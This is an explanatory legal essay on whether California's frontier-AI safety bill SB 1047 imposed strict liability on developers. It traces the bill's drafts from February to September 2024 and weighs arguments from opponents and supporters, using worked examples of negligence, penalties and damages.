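# Did California's SB 1047 impose strict liability? The dispute over its standard

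## Negligence, strict liability and what the bill regulated

California Senate Bill 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. It covered few companies. The version that both houses passed at the end of August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning (further training) such a model on a large enough scale. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and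 disasters of similar size. It required developers to write and follow a safety plan, test the model, be able to shut it down, and withhold it from release if it posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so no court has applied it.

Much of the fight over SB 1047 was about liability, meaning who has to pay or answer in court when something goes wrong. Opponents said the bill would make developers liable for whatever other people did with their models, and some called that strict liability. Supporters replied that the bill required only reasonable care. Strict liability has a fairly settled meaning in American law and is easiest to understand by comparison with negligence, the ordinary rule.

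### Paying for carelessness and paying regardless

Under a negligence rule, a person who fails to take reasonable care and injures someone as a result has to pay for the injury. California's rule is in section 1714 of its Civil Code. In Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714*, the opening sentence makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person, as well as for those they cause on purpose. The section covers household accidents such as the one in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), where a guest cut his hand on a cracked faucet handle. The California Supreme Court based its analysis on section 1714 and refused to throw out the claim without a trial. The section also covers AI companies, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for an April 2024 hearing on the bill, listed it as existing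 law.

In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove fault. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the standard jury instruction, requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care* sets out the test for negligence, in which jurors compare the defendant's conduct with how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the same situation.

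An analysis of *AB 316* (2025), a later AI bill in the California Legislature, describes a hypothetical company, XYZ Corp., that sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To cut costs, XYZ skips several recommended safety steps and never adequately tests how the software handles construction zones. A car then meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian can win a negligence claim by showing that a reasonable software company would have tested for something as common as a road closure. If XYZ had done all the testing a reasonable company would do, and the car had crashed because of a flaw that testing would not find, the claim would fail.

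Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts have usually applied it to certain products, dangerous animals and other abnormally dangerous activities, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *AB 316* (2025). In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of harm caused by a neighbor's pet tiger and by flying rubble from a dynamite blast.

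Someone who sues a manufacturer over a defective product does not have to prove carelessness but does have to prove the defect. When the alleged defect is in the design, courts often weigh the design's risks against its usefulness. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, notes that this test brings design cases closer to negligence, so the line between negligence and strict liability is less clear in practice than the definitions suggest.

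Weil would like the law to impose strict liability on frontier AI development, as it does on the use of dynamite. But in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, published in February 2024, the month SB 1047 was introduced, Weil described existing law as requiring provable negligence and proposed strict liability as a reform. So even an advocate of strict liability for AI did not think developers were generally subject to it already.

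### The difference in dollars

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million harm, which is an expected loss of $5 million. A $2 million precaution would halve that chance, reducing the expected loss by $2.5 million. A reasonable developer would take the precaution, and a developer who didn't would be negligent. If the only available precaution had the same effect but cost $10 million, reasonable care would not require it, because it would cost more than the expected loss it prevented.

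In symbols, let *B* be the cost of the precaution, *L* the size of the loss, and *p₀* and *p₁* the chance of the loss without and with the precaution. On this way of reckoning, reasonable care calls for the precaution when

*B* < (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L*.

The two rules give different results when the developer takes the $2 million precaution and the harm happens anyway, as it still would one time in two hundred.

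| Rule | Developer took the $2 million precaution | Developer left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Pays nothing | Pays $500 million |
| Strict liability | Pays $500 million | Pays $500 million |

The $500 million in the negligence row depends on the victims being able to prove causation. That might be difficult, since half of such harms would have happened even with the precaution in place.

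In this example, strict liability doesn't make a developer more careful than negligence does. A strictly liable developer also gains by spending $2 million to cut its expected payout by $2.5 million, and also loses by spending $10 million for the same cut. The two rules differ in who bears the risk that remains. Under negligence the victims bear it, so the careful developer's expected cost is the $2 million it spent. Strict liability shifts that risk to the developer, which raises its expected cost to $4.5 million. The dispute over the label mattered because that difference could decide whether a company releases a model at all, particularly one it means to give away.

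Real cases seldom come with numbers like these, but courts sometimes reason this way. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. Going without one was common at the time, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. On that reasoning, an AI developer could not defend itself just by pointing out that its competitors were equally lax.

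For frontier AI, the probabilities are the contentious part. If a jury believed that the $10 million precaution would have cut the chance of disaster from 5% to 2.5%, the expected saving would be $12.5 million, and leaving it out would be negligent. A developer could fairly complain that such a rule is demanding, or that nobody can tell in advance what it requires, but both complaints can be true of a negligence rule.

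### Four questions inside one word

The word "liable" is imprecise, and in the debate over SB 1047 it covered at least four questions: what conduct breaks the law, whether the rule requires fault, who may sue, and what the court may order.

A negligence claim requires an injury, so a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody owes no damages. The driver can still get a ticket, because a regulatory statute can forbid the conduct itself. SB 1047 took this regulatory approach. Releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm would have violated it even if the harm never occurred. One argument for this approach comes from Ramakrishnan (2026), who argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of damages can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or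 neutral experts to examine those risks beforehand.

Of the four questions, only whether the rule requires fault separates negligence from strict liability, but people use the term "strict liability" more loosely. In 2025 the trade group TechNet opposed AB 316, a California bill to stop defendants from arguing as a defense that an AI system had caused the harm autonomously, and warned that it risked imposing strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that the bill removed one theoretical defense and did not change the basis for liability. The Assembly committee had the stronger argument because, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) pointed out, plaintiffs would still have to establish every element of their claims, which in a negligence suit include carelessness.

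Under section 1714, the injured person may sue, whereas SB 1047 left enforcement almost entirely to the state's Attorney General. The possible remedies also differ. A court may award damages to cover a victim's loss, impose a civil penalty that goes to the state, or issue an injunction ordering the defendant to do something or stop doing it. Neither who may sue nor what a court may order determines whether fault is necessary. A legislature could let only the Attorney General sue and still make developers pay for blameless accidents, or it could let every victim sue but require proof of carelessness. Supporters therefore did not answer the charge of strict liability by saying that only the Attorney General could enforce the bill, nor did opponents prove it by pointing to the size of the penalties.

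### Harm that other people do

Negligence law has long held people liable for failing to guard against what others will foreseeably do. A law can therefore make a developer liable for a crime that a stranger commits with its model and still require fault. The charge that SB 1047 imposed strict liability was persuasive in large part because holding a developer liable for such misuse can seem possible only without a fault requirement.

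Section 1714 itself applies the duty of ordinary care to the design, distribution and marketing of firearms, even though most of the harm guns do is caused by people other than the maker (a federal statute now shields gunmakers from many such suits). Adults who give alcohol to underage guests at home can be liable for resulting injuries, according to the Shouse Law Group, a California law firm. The firm also cites a California Supreme Court ruling that universities must protect students from foreseeable violence during classes. Kierans and colleagues write that nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate. In each case, the defendant is at fault for its own failure to take care, even though someone else's act leads to the injury.

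A May 2024 article in Lawfare applied this to AI. A company owes its duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people with whom it has no contract. Frontier developers whose carelessness in developing, storing or releasing a system caused physical harm could therefore be sued for damages with or without SB 1047.

It is harder to say how exposed developers are to tort liability when others misuse their models. The victim has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and the developer can argue that an independent force broke the chain of causation. A court might see a criminal who copies a model, removes its safeguards and combines it with other tools as such a force, but it might also find that the developer should have expected this. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers who obtain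 a safety certificate from tort liability for their customers' misuse, which would be worth little if no such liability existed.

Suppose the $500 million harm in the earlier example is a cyberattack by a customer, and the $2 million precaution is a monitoring system that would catch half of the customers who attempt one. Under a negligence rule, a developer that did not install the system may have to pay for the customer's attack, while a developer that installed it pays nothing, even if the attacker gets past it. The careless developer is "liable for downstream misuse", but neither developer is strictly liable.

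### Breaking a rule without carelessness

The term "strict liability" also has some basis if it refers to duties that don't mention reasonable care, which many statutes contain. SB 1047 had several of these alongside its duties of reasonable care. The final text required a developer to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first putting a model to use, and to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it. If the executive who had to sign the statement fell ill and it went in on day 31, the developer would have broken the law and could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

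Lawyers sometimes call such rules strict liability, particularly in criminal and regulatory law, where speeding is the familiar example. Many ordinary laws impose strict liability in that sense. But the developer's wrong is the late filing, which does not make it responsible for every later harm that involves its model. Having to pay $500 million for a disaster that reasonable care could not prevent is a much heavier burden, and that prospect made the accusation against SB 1047 alarming.

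### The 2023 outline

Wiener's side had used loose language about liability before SB 1047 existed. In September 2023, the senator unveiled SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act, as an intent bill, which in California states what the legislature hopes to enact. It was too late in the year for the bill to move through the normal process, and Wiener released it to collect comments. The law firm Akin noted in *California Senate Bill 294* that the outline did not define "frontier" models.

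The press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, promised "strong liability for damages caused by foreseeable safety risks." Further down, it attached strong liability to "those who fail to take appropriate precautions" against malicious uses and unintended consequences. Foreseeable risks and missing precautions are the ingredients of negligence. Someone who read only the first phrase could reasonably have expected developers to be liable however careful they had been, because it does not mention precautions and "strong" is not a legal standard. The reference to malicious uses means that liability for other people's misuse was part of the plan from the start.

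SB 294 never became law, according to a later update to BABL AI's *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud* (2023). Wiener replaced the outline with a fully drafted bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024.

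## The early versions and the first claims, February to mid-August 2024

SB 1047 contained most of the disputed language from the start. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), centered on "hazardous capability", meaning a model's ability to make a critical harm significantly easier to cause. A developer could make what the bill called a positive safety determination if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had such a capability or came close to having one. It could then certify this to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and skip most of the other duties.

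Anyone else had to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" either that the developer's work would not lead to a model with a hazardous capability, whether its own or a derivative, or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms.

Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence. It is more demanding than "reasonable care", which replaced it in August, because it depends on how sure the developer can be of the result, not only on what the developer does. A company might plan every test and safeguard that a reasonable developer would, and its experts might still be unable to tell whether a determined group could get a usable weapon design out of the model. That company may well have taken reasonable care, but it would lack reasonable assurance, so the February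 text would have barred it from training the model. This standard goes beyond ordinary negligence, but it isn't strict liability, because a disaster alone would not have put a company with a sound protocol in breach of the duty.

Before release, the developer also had to implement "reasonable safeguards" to prevent an individual from using the model or a derivative of it to cause a critical harm. If an "unreasonable risk" of that remained, the developer could not release the model. A few duties were not limited by what was reasonable. For example, the developer had to be able to shut the model down and had to implement "all covered guidance", which included official standards and industry best practices. A developer that missed an item of guidance would have broken the law however careful it had been, just as it would have by filing a form late.

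The bill required the Attorney General to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating it. A court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30% for later violations. It could also award damages to "persons aggrieved", issue an injunction or order the developer to delete the model. Injunctions and deletion orders required harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the clauses on penalties and damages had no such condition.

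A little-noticed passage in the February text is good evidence that this version did not impose strict liability. It directed the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a hazardous capability. The division had to consider how rigorous the developer's protocol was, how it compared with those of similar developers, whether following it might have avoided the harm, and how carefully the developer had investigated the risks. Under strict liability, a jury would have little reason to consider these factors, because the developer would be liable however careful it had been.

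### The spring and June amendments

By 16 April, when the Senate amended the bill for the third time, the positive safety determination in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had become the "limited duty exemption", which developers could choose whether to seek. A developer that made a "good faith error" about whether its model qualified would still count as complying with the exemption rules if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. The April text also allowed punitive damages and let the Attorney General decide whether to sue.

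The Senate passed the bill on 21 May (Foley & Lardner, 2024). The biggest changes to the standard came with a hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 18 June. The committee abolished the limited duty exemption on the ground that it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill that treated all models above a certain size as risky (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). The good-faith clause applied only to the exemption, so it disappeared as well.

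The committee also redefined reasonable assurance as assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an *unreasonable risk* of causing or enabling a critical harm. That is easier to be confident about than the absence of any hazardous capability or the sufficiency of every safeguard. By then the bill also stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty."

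Another June change made the bill stricter. Earlier versions directed developers to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The committee worried that this only required them to try their best, so it substituted a flat prohibition. The new wording left unclear whether a developer would violate the bill if it had tested carefully and reasonably concluded that the risk was acceptable, but turned out to be wrong. A court would probably have judged the risk by what a reasonable developer could have known at the time, since the word "unreasonable" would otherwise add little. But the prohibition did not specify that standard, and the bill no longer contained the clause on honest mistakes.

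| | 7 February | 16 April | After the June committee amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the protocol had to assure | No hazardous capability, or safeguards sufficient to prevent critical harm | Same | No model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Honest mistakes | No clause | Excused only for the exemption, if reported and the model halted | No clause |
| Other people's fine-tuning for which the original developer remained responsible | No limit | No limit | Less than 3 × 10^25 operations |
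| Remedies that required harm or an imminent threat | Injunctions and deletion | Same | Injunctions, deletion, damages and shutdown orders, by the committee's summary, but not civil penalties |

### What opponents said

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) was an early opponent. In April, CalChamber (2024) objected that the bill's duties were vague and impractical and its penalties harsh, including possible criminal liability. In later, more specific arguments, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in June, CalChamber warned that developers might be "held liable for downstream uses over which they have no control". It wanted liability to rest with the malicious user instead of "automatically defaulting to the developer who could not foresee" every harmful use.

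This claim comes close to accusing the bill of strict liability without using the term, since a developer that pays automatically for a use it could not foresee is paying without fault. But the bill did not make liability automatic. The Attorney General had to show a violation, and the main duties on misuse required reasonable safeguards and prohibited unreasonable risks. CalChamber's complaint that nobody could tell in advance what those words required was stronger.

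A coalition of organizations and individuals made a related charge in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*. The letter is undated, but it mentions both the limited duty exemption and the $100 million cost threshold, which suggests that the coalition wrote it shortly before the June hearing. The signatories argued that the exemption would make developers "guarantee that their models cannot be misused", even before training, and could expose them to criminal and civil liability for actions beyond their control. This misdescribed the exemption. Developers could train a model without one by following the ordinary duties, and those that wanted one had to meet a reasonableness test, which is much less demanding than a guarantee.

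Other critics focused on open models, which anyone can download and alter. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a collection of criticism compiled by the trade group Chamber of Progress, includes a warning from Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation that open-source developers would assume "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". In the same collection, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of Answer.AI, complained of "undue burdens on AI development". He also feared that the broad definition of a covered model could turn well-intentioned developers into criminals.

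The startup accelerator Y Combinator went further, claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" because the bill's certifications were made under penalty of perjury. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter of 1 July, Wiener (2024) called this categorically false, because perjury requires a knowing falsehood and a wrong prediction is not one. Wiener was right about this, and a crime that requires lying is very far from liability without fault.

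The coalition and CalChamber spoke of liability for what other people did, and Askonas spoke of indefinite liability. None of them applied the term "strict liability" to the bill in these statements. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) used the term in August, but about product law.

### Replies from both sides of the strict liability question

In early May, some defenders of the bill answered the charge by pointing out that other proposals had called for strict liability and this one did not. They said a developer would be liable only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, ignored the bill's requirements and acted in bad faith. They also said a good-faith attempt at reasonable precautions would be a complete defense, even after a catastrophe.

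The last part was wrong. The April clause protected only a developer that had misjudged whether its model qualified for the exemption. If a developer skipped the exemption and wrote a protocol it sincerely believed in but that left out an obvious test, its good faith would not have helped. The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance, which depended on whether the precautions were good enough rather than on the developer's honesty. A developer with reasonable safeguards would have met the duty to have them, but it still had to meet the other requirements. The bill no longer had a good-faith clause after June.

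Gabriel Weil advocated strict liability, so he had no interest in playing down the bill's liability. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024), published on 8 May, faulted the bill for holding developers liable only when they failed to take the precautions it set out. Weil argued that nobody yet knew how to make the AI systems safe, so a developer might take every listed precaution and still cause a catastrophe. He also expected the Attorney General to find it extraordinarily difficult to prove that a protocol lacked reasonable assurance if no one had thought of a better safety strategy at the time.

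Weil wanted courts to treat frontier training as an abnormally dangerous activity. Under the test Weil quoted, strict liability applies when an activity is uncommon and carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even if everyone involved takes reasonable care. SB 1047, by contrast, penalized only developers that broke its rules. Weil thought those rules reasonable and would have kept them, but also wanted developers to pay for harm their systems caused even when they had followed every rule. Weil would have welcomed the strict liability that CalChamber feared, but did not find it in the bill. That reading fits the text of the time better than CalChamber's does.

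### Wiener's letter and the answer from Andreessen Horowitz

In the same letter of 1 July, Wiener argued that the bill imposed much narrower liability than developers already faced. Under existing tort law, anyone harmed by a model could sue its developer, whatever the model's size. Under SB 1047, only the Attorney General could sue, and "if and only if" a developer failed to perform a safety evaluation or take steps against catastrophic risk and a catastrophe then occurred.

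This did not match the bill's text that day. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, the Attorney General could seek an injunction over an imminent threat to public safety, before anyone was harmed. Civil penalties required neither harm nor a threat. A company that trained a covered model without writing a protocol could owe up to 10% of the model's non-labor development cost, even if nothing bad happened.

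The Assembly amended the bill again on 3 July, but Wiener's claim still seems to have been wrong. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, later contrasted the August amendments with the earlier version, under which the Attorney General could sue for negligence before a catastrophic event. Wiener had described something like a tort suit, but the bill also penalized a breach alone. His mistake made the bill look milder than it was, but it does not support the charge of strict liability, because the Attorney General still had to prove a violation.

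The comparison with existing law was also less reassuring than it sounded, because the bill added to a developer's duties under other law. If a developer caused a catastrophe, both the Attorney General and the victims could have sued.

Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August with *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), in which its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that the bill "creates new civil liability". The firm listed new obligations such as cybersecurity protections, detailed testing and outside audits, and pointed out that the industry had no standard measures of AI safety by which to judge compliance. The July text enforced these obligations with penalties of 10% of the cost of the computing power, rising to 30%, and with orders to shut down or delete a model. The firm was right that this liability was new, because ordinary negligence law does not fine a company that has injured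 nobody.

The firm's account of existing law was weaker. It argued that tort liability for software is limited because contracts usually govern its use, and it cited a California Supreme Court ruling that bars negligence claims for "pure economic loss" in deference to a contract. But a person injured in an attack on a water system has suffered more than economic loss and probably has no contract with the company whose model the attacker used. The rule would not have stopped such victims from suing, and mass casualties were central to what the bill called critical harm.

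The phrase "strict liability" appears in a footnote to the letter. The firm wrote that even under strict product liability, companies become liable only once they sell or distribute a defective product, while SB 1047 regulated developers before they had released anything. This objection is about timing, and a rule can apply early and still require fault, as a building code does when it makes a contractor take sensible precautions before anyone moves in.

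Andreessen Horowitz also criticized the bill's definition of reasonable assurance, which said only that the term did not mean full or practical certainty. That was a fair description of the text, which left developers unsure whether they needed 90% confidence or 99%, or whether to measure assurance with a number at all. A fault standard this vague can deter a cautious company from training or releasing a model, as strict liability can, which may be one reason people confused the two.

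### Modified copies of open models

The complaint about downstream use was most serious for open models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Once a company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine the model's behavior), it can do neither, and someone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away.

Opponents often criticized the bill's shutdown requirement because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that amendments in early June exempted models a developer had released under an open license. The committee then redrafted the rule to cover only derivatives the developer controlled. Andreessen Horowitz objected that this limit applied to derivatives and not to covered models themselves. The objection had little practical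 force because the committee's definition of derivatives included even unmodified copies of a covered model.

The duty to prevent misuse was harder to get around. In the February and April versions, any modified copy of a model counted as a derivative, however much further training it had received. On a literal reading, a developer could publish a harmless model, a stranger could spend more on training it than the developer had, and the developer would still have had to guard against misuse of the resulting model. Askonas's warning was therefore a reasonable reading of the text, though "indefinite liability" overstated it, since the developer only needed reasonable safeguards. Some of the bill's defenders agreed that the definition needed fixing, and Wiener apparently did too. Transformer's news report *Wiener* says that at a town hall before the June amendments, the senator promised to clarify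 that developers would not be liable once someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model.

The committee set a fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much computing power became the developer of a new covered model and took over responsibility for it. Below the threshold, the original developer remained responsible. A startup making small changes was therefore not a "developer" under the June text and did not take on a developer's duties. Andreessen Horowitz was wrong when it told Wiener that practically anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law.

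The original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else had changed it using 30% of the computing power that made a model a covered model. If the initial training cost $100 million, another party could spend nearly $30 million on changes before responsibility passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much modification. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). It also cited OpenAI's own guidance that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data. The committee's answer was to let the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold from 2027.

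Whether an open developer could comply therefore depended on the model. If the developer's own attempts at hostile fine-tuning showed that the model stayed well short of helping with a critical harm, it could publish the weights and cite the tests. If an inexpensive modification would turn the model into a serious aid to building a biological weapon, no safeguard would hold once the weights were downloaded, so the bill effectively banned open release. Open-source advocates had good reason to fight such a heavy burden, but the developer would have been at fault for publishing something it knew, or should have known, to be dangerous. Weil accepted that the bill might substantially inhibit open-source development but thought the risk justified this, because developers who could not be confident that a model was safe in the wrong hands should restrict access to it.

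## The August amendments and the final text

On 15 August 2024, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 by 11 votes to 3, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The committee's amendments replaced the bill's central standard and narrowed its penalties. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed many of the changes.

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) had offered to support the bill if the legislature rewrote it. The company's main objection was that the state could sue for large penalties over an inadequate safety protocol before any harm had occurred. Anthropic considered this premature because researchers were still working out which precautions were effective. It wanted companies to write their own protocols and to share liability if a substandard protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, even if somebody else had helped cause it.

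Anthropic was therefore asking for developers to be liable for other people's misuse of their models, but only if the developers were at fault. It argued that a laptop maker cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, whereas an AI developer can in principle train a model to refuse. On this view, developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

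The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's proposals and left out many others. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one it had suggested. The company thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but it was not certain.

### From assurance to care

The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Nathan Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, writing on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm.

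The reasonable care standard is probably less demanding than the reasonable assurance standard it replaced. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reached that conclusion and predicted that the change would bring less rigor in safety but more legal certainty, since courts have applied the reasonable care standard for centuries. The difference is clearest before training. Under the August text, a company that had taken every sensible precaution could train a model even if it lacked reasonable assurance about what the model would be able to do.

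The two standards differ less at release. If a company's experts cannot tell whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a reasonable developer might well hold the model back until they can tell. Uncertainty about a very large harm is a reason for caution, so a developer could not satisfy the duty of care just by pointing out that nobody knew whether the model was dangerous.

The amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and they removed the perjury provision, which had been the bill's only criminal penalty. Both amendments changed the consequences of a breach but not the care that developers owed.

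### What the enrolled text required

The enrolled text, which the California Legislature sent to Newsom on 9 September, set out most of the safety duties in section 22603. Under subsection (a), a developer had to do several things before training a covered model:

- put reasonable cybersecurity protections in place;
- be able to shut the model down promptly;
- write a safety and security protocol, and make sure staff followed it as written;
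- take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm.

The protocol had to describe precautions that would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed such a risk. Under subsection (b), before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep detailed test records, and take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. The developer also had to take reasonable care to ensure, "to the extent reasonably possible," that the model's actions could be traced to it.

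Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks.

These factors closely resemble the ones that the February version had suggested for jury instructions. The text called them "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer would not win just by showing that its protocol was as good as its competitors', or automatically lose because its protocol was weak.

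The bill also excluded from the definition of critical harm any harm caused by information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm done by other software to which the developer's model had not materially contributed. The developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm. According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's activities. These exclusions are not evidence of a fault requirement, because strict liability also requires causation.

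For a first violation, the civil penalty could reach 10% of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model. For later violations, it could reach 30%. Death, bodily harm, property damage or theft could trigger a penalty even if it was not a critical harm. A developer that neglected its cybersecurity could therefore owe a penalty if someone stole the model, even if the thief never used it.

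The Attorney General could also seek damages, an injunction and legal fees. Punitive damages were available only under the Civil Code's existing rule, which requires oppression, fraud or malice, not just carelessness.

Sections 22606(e) and 22608 left other law in place. Victims could still sue for negligence, and they could also sue under strict liability if a court agreed with Weil that training frontier models is abnormally dangerous. SB 1047 would not have created or prevented that strict liability.

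### A model with $200 million of training compute

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on the computing power to train a model. The penalty could be up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one. The developer releases the model, and a criminal may or may not use it in a cyberattack on a power grid that does $500 million of damage.

| | SB 1047's final text | A strict liability rule |
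|---|---|---|
| Careful developer, attack happens | Owes nothing | Owes $500 million in damages |
| Careless developer, attack happens | Owes up to $20 million for a first violation, plus damages of up to $500 million and possibly punitive damages | Owes $500 million in damages |
| Careless developer, no harm or imminent threat | Owes no penalty or damages, but a court could order it to fix the problem | Owes nothing |

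In the first case, the final text worked like a negligence standard, because the developer had met all its duties and the Attorney General had no violation to sue over.

In the second case, the Attorney General would have to show that the carelessness caused the damage. The penalty is small compared with the damages, which the developer might have owed under ordinary negligence law anyway. The text did not settle whether several failures in one release would count as separate violations, which could make the penalty larger.

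The third case shows that the bill was tougher than strict liability in one respect, because it let the Attorney General act against carelessness that had harmed no one. Strict liability applies only once somebody suffers harm. The August amendments weakened this power. Under the July text, the same developer could have owed $20 million.

The enrolled text still let the Attorney General seek an injunction before critical harm was imminent or had occurred, though some commentators misread it. Brookings wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, and Consumer Watchdog wrote that even an injunction had to wait for a catastrophe. Anthropic read the text correctly and complained that the Attorney General could still use injunctions to enforce the entire bill before any harm. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only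 against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury, so filing a form late would probably not have been enough.

### The ban on releasing a dangerous model

A careful developer avoids liability only if it has complied with every duty, and section 22603(c) makes compliance less certain. The subsection keeps the June version's ban on releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It does not mention care or what the developer knew. The four considerations in section 22606(b) do not clearly apply to it, because they concern only whether a developer "exercised reasonable care."

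An opponent could have made a serious argument for strict liability from this wording. The drafters wrote "reasonable care" into several neighboring duties but not this one, and courts often presume that such differences are deliberate. Section 22603(a) also referred to taking reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which implies that a developer could take care and still produce one.

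Suppose the developer runs every sensible test, finds nothing alarming and releases the model. A year later, an attacker discovers an ability that no test available at release would have revealed. On the strict reading, the danger existed at release, so the developer broke the law without being careless. It could owe the $20 million penalty and $500 million in damages.

The main answer is the same as for the June wording. A court would probably have judged the risk by what a reasonable developer could have known at the time, as courts do in negligence cases. The sponsors' summary similarly defined "unreasonable risk" as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. By that test, releasing the model was lawful, because nobody could have known about the hidden ability.

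The ban also had a purpose that did not depend on hindsight. A developer might take reasonable care in training and testing a model, yet find that the model is dangerous and that no safeguard works. Section 22603(c) would stop it from releasing that model.

An opponent could reply that California juries may use hindsight when they judge whether a product's design is defective, which is one reason product liability counts as strict. But SB 1047 did not use the language of product defects, and it placed the ban among duties of reasonable care, so a court would probably have followed negligence law instead.

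Even on the strict reading, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. A developer that released a useful model with a tiny, well-understood risk would not have been liable under section 22603(c) if the disaster happened, but would have been under full strict liability.

A few other duties did not mention reasonableness, so the strict reading is harder to rebut for them. Suppose a developer installs the best shutdown system available, and a flaw that no inspection would have found disables it during an attack. The Attorney General could argue that the developer lacked the required ability to shut the model down and that this caused the later damage. A court might hold that installing a system that passed every test was enough, but the text contained no exception for blameless failures. If the Attorney General's argument succeeded, the developer would be liable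 without fault, though only for harm that a working shutdown would have prevented.

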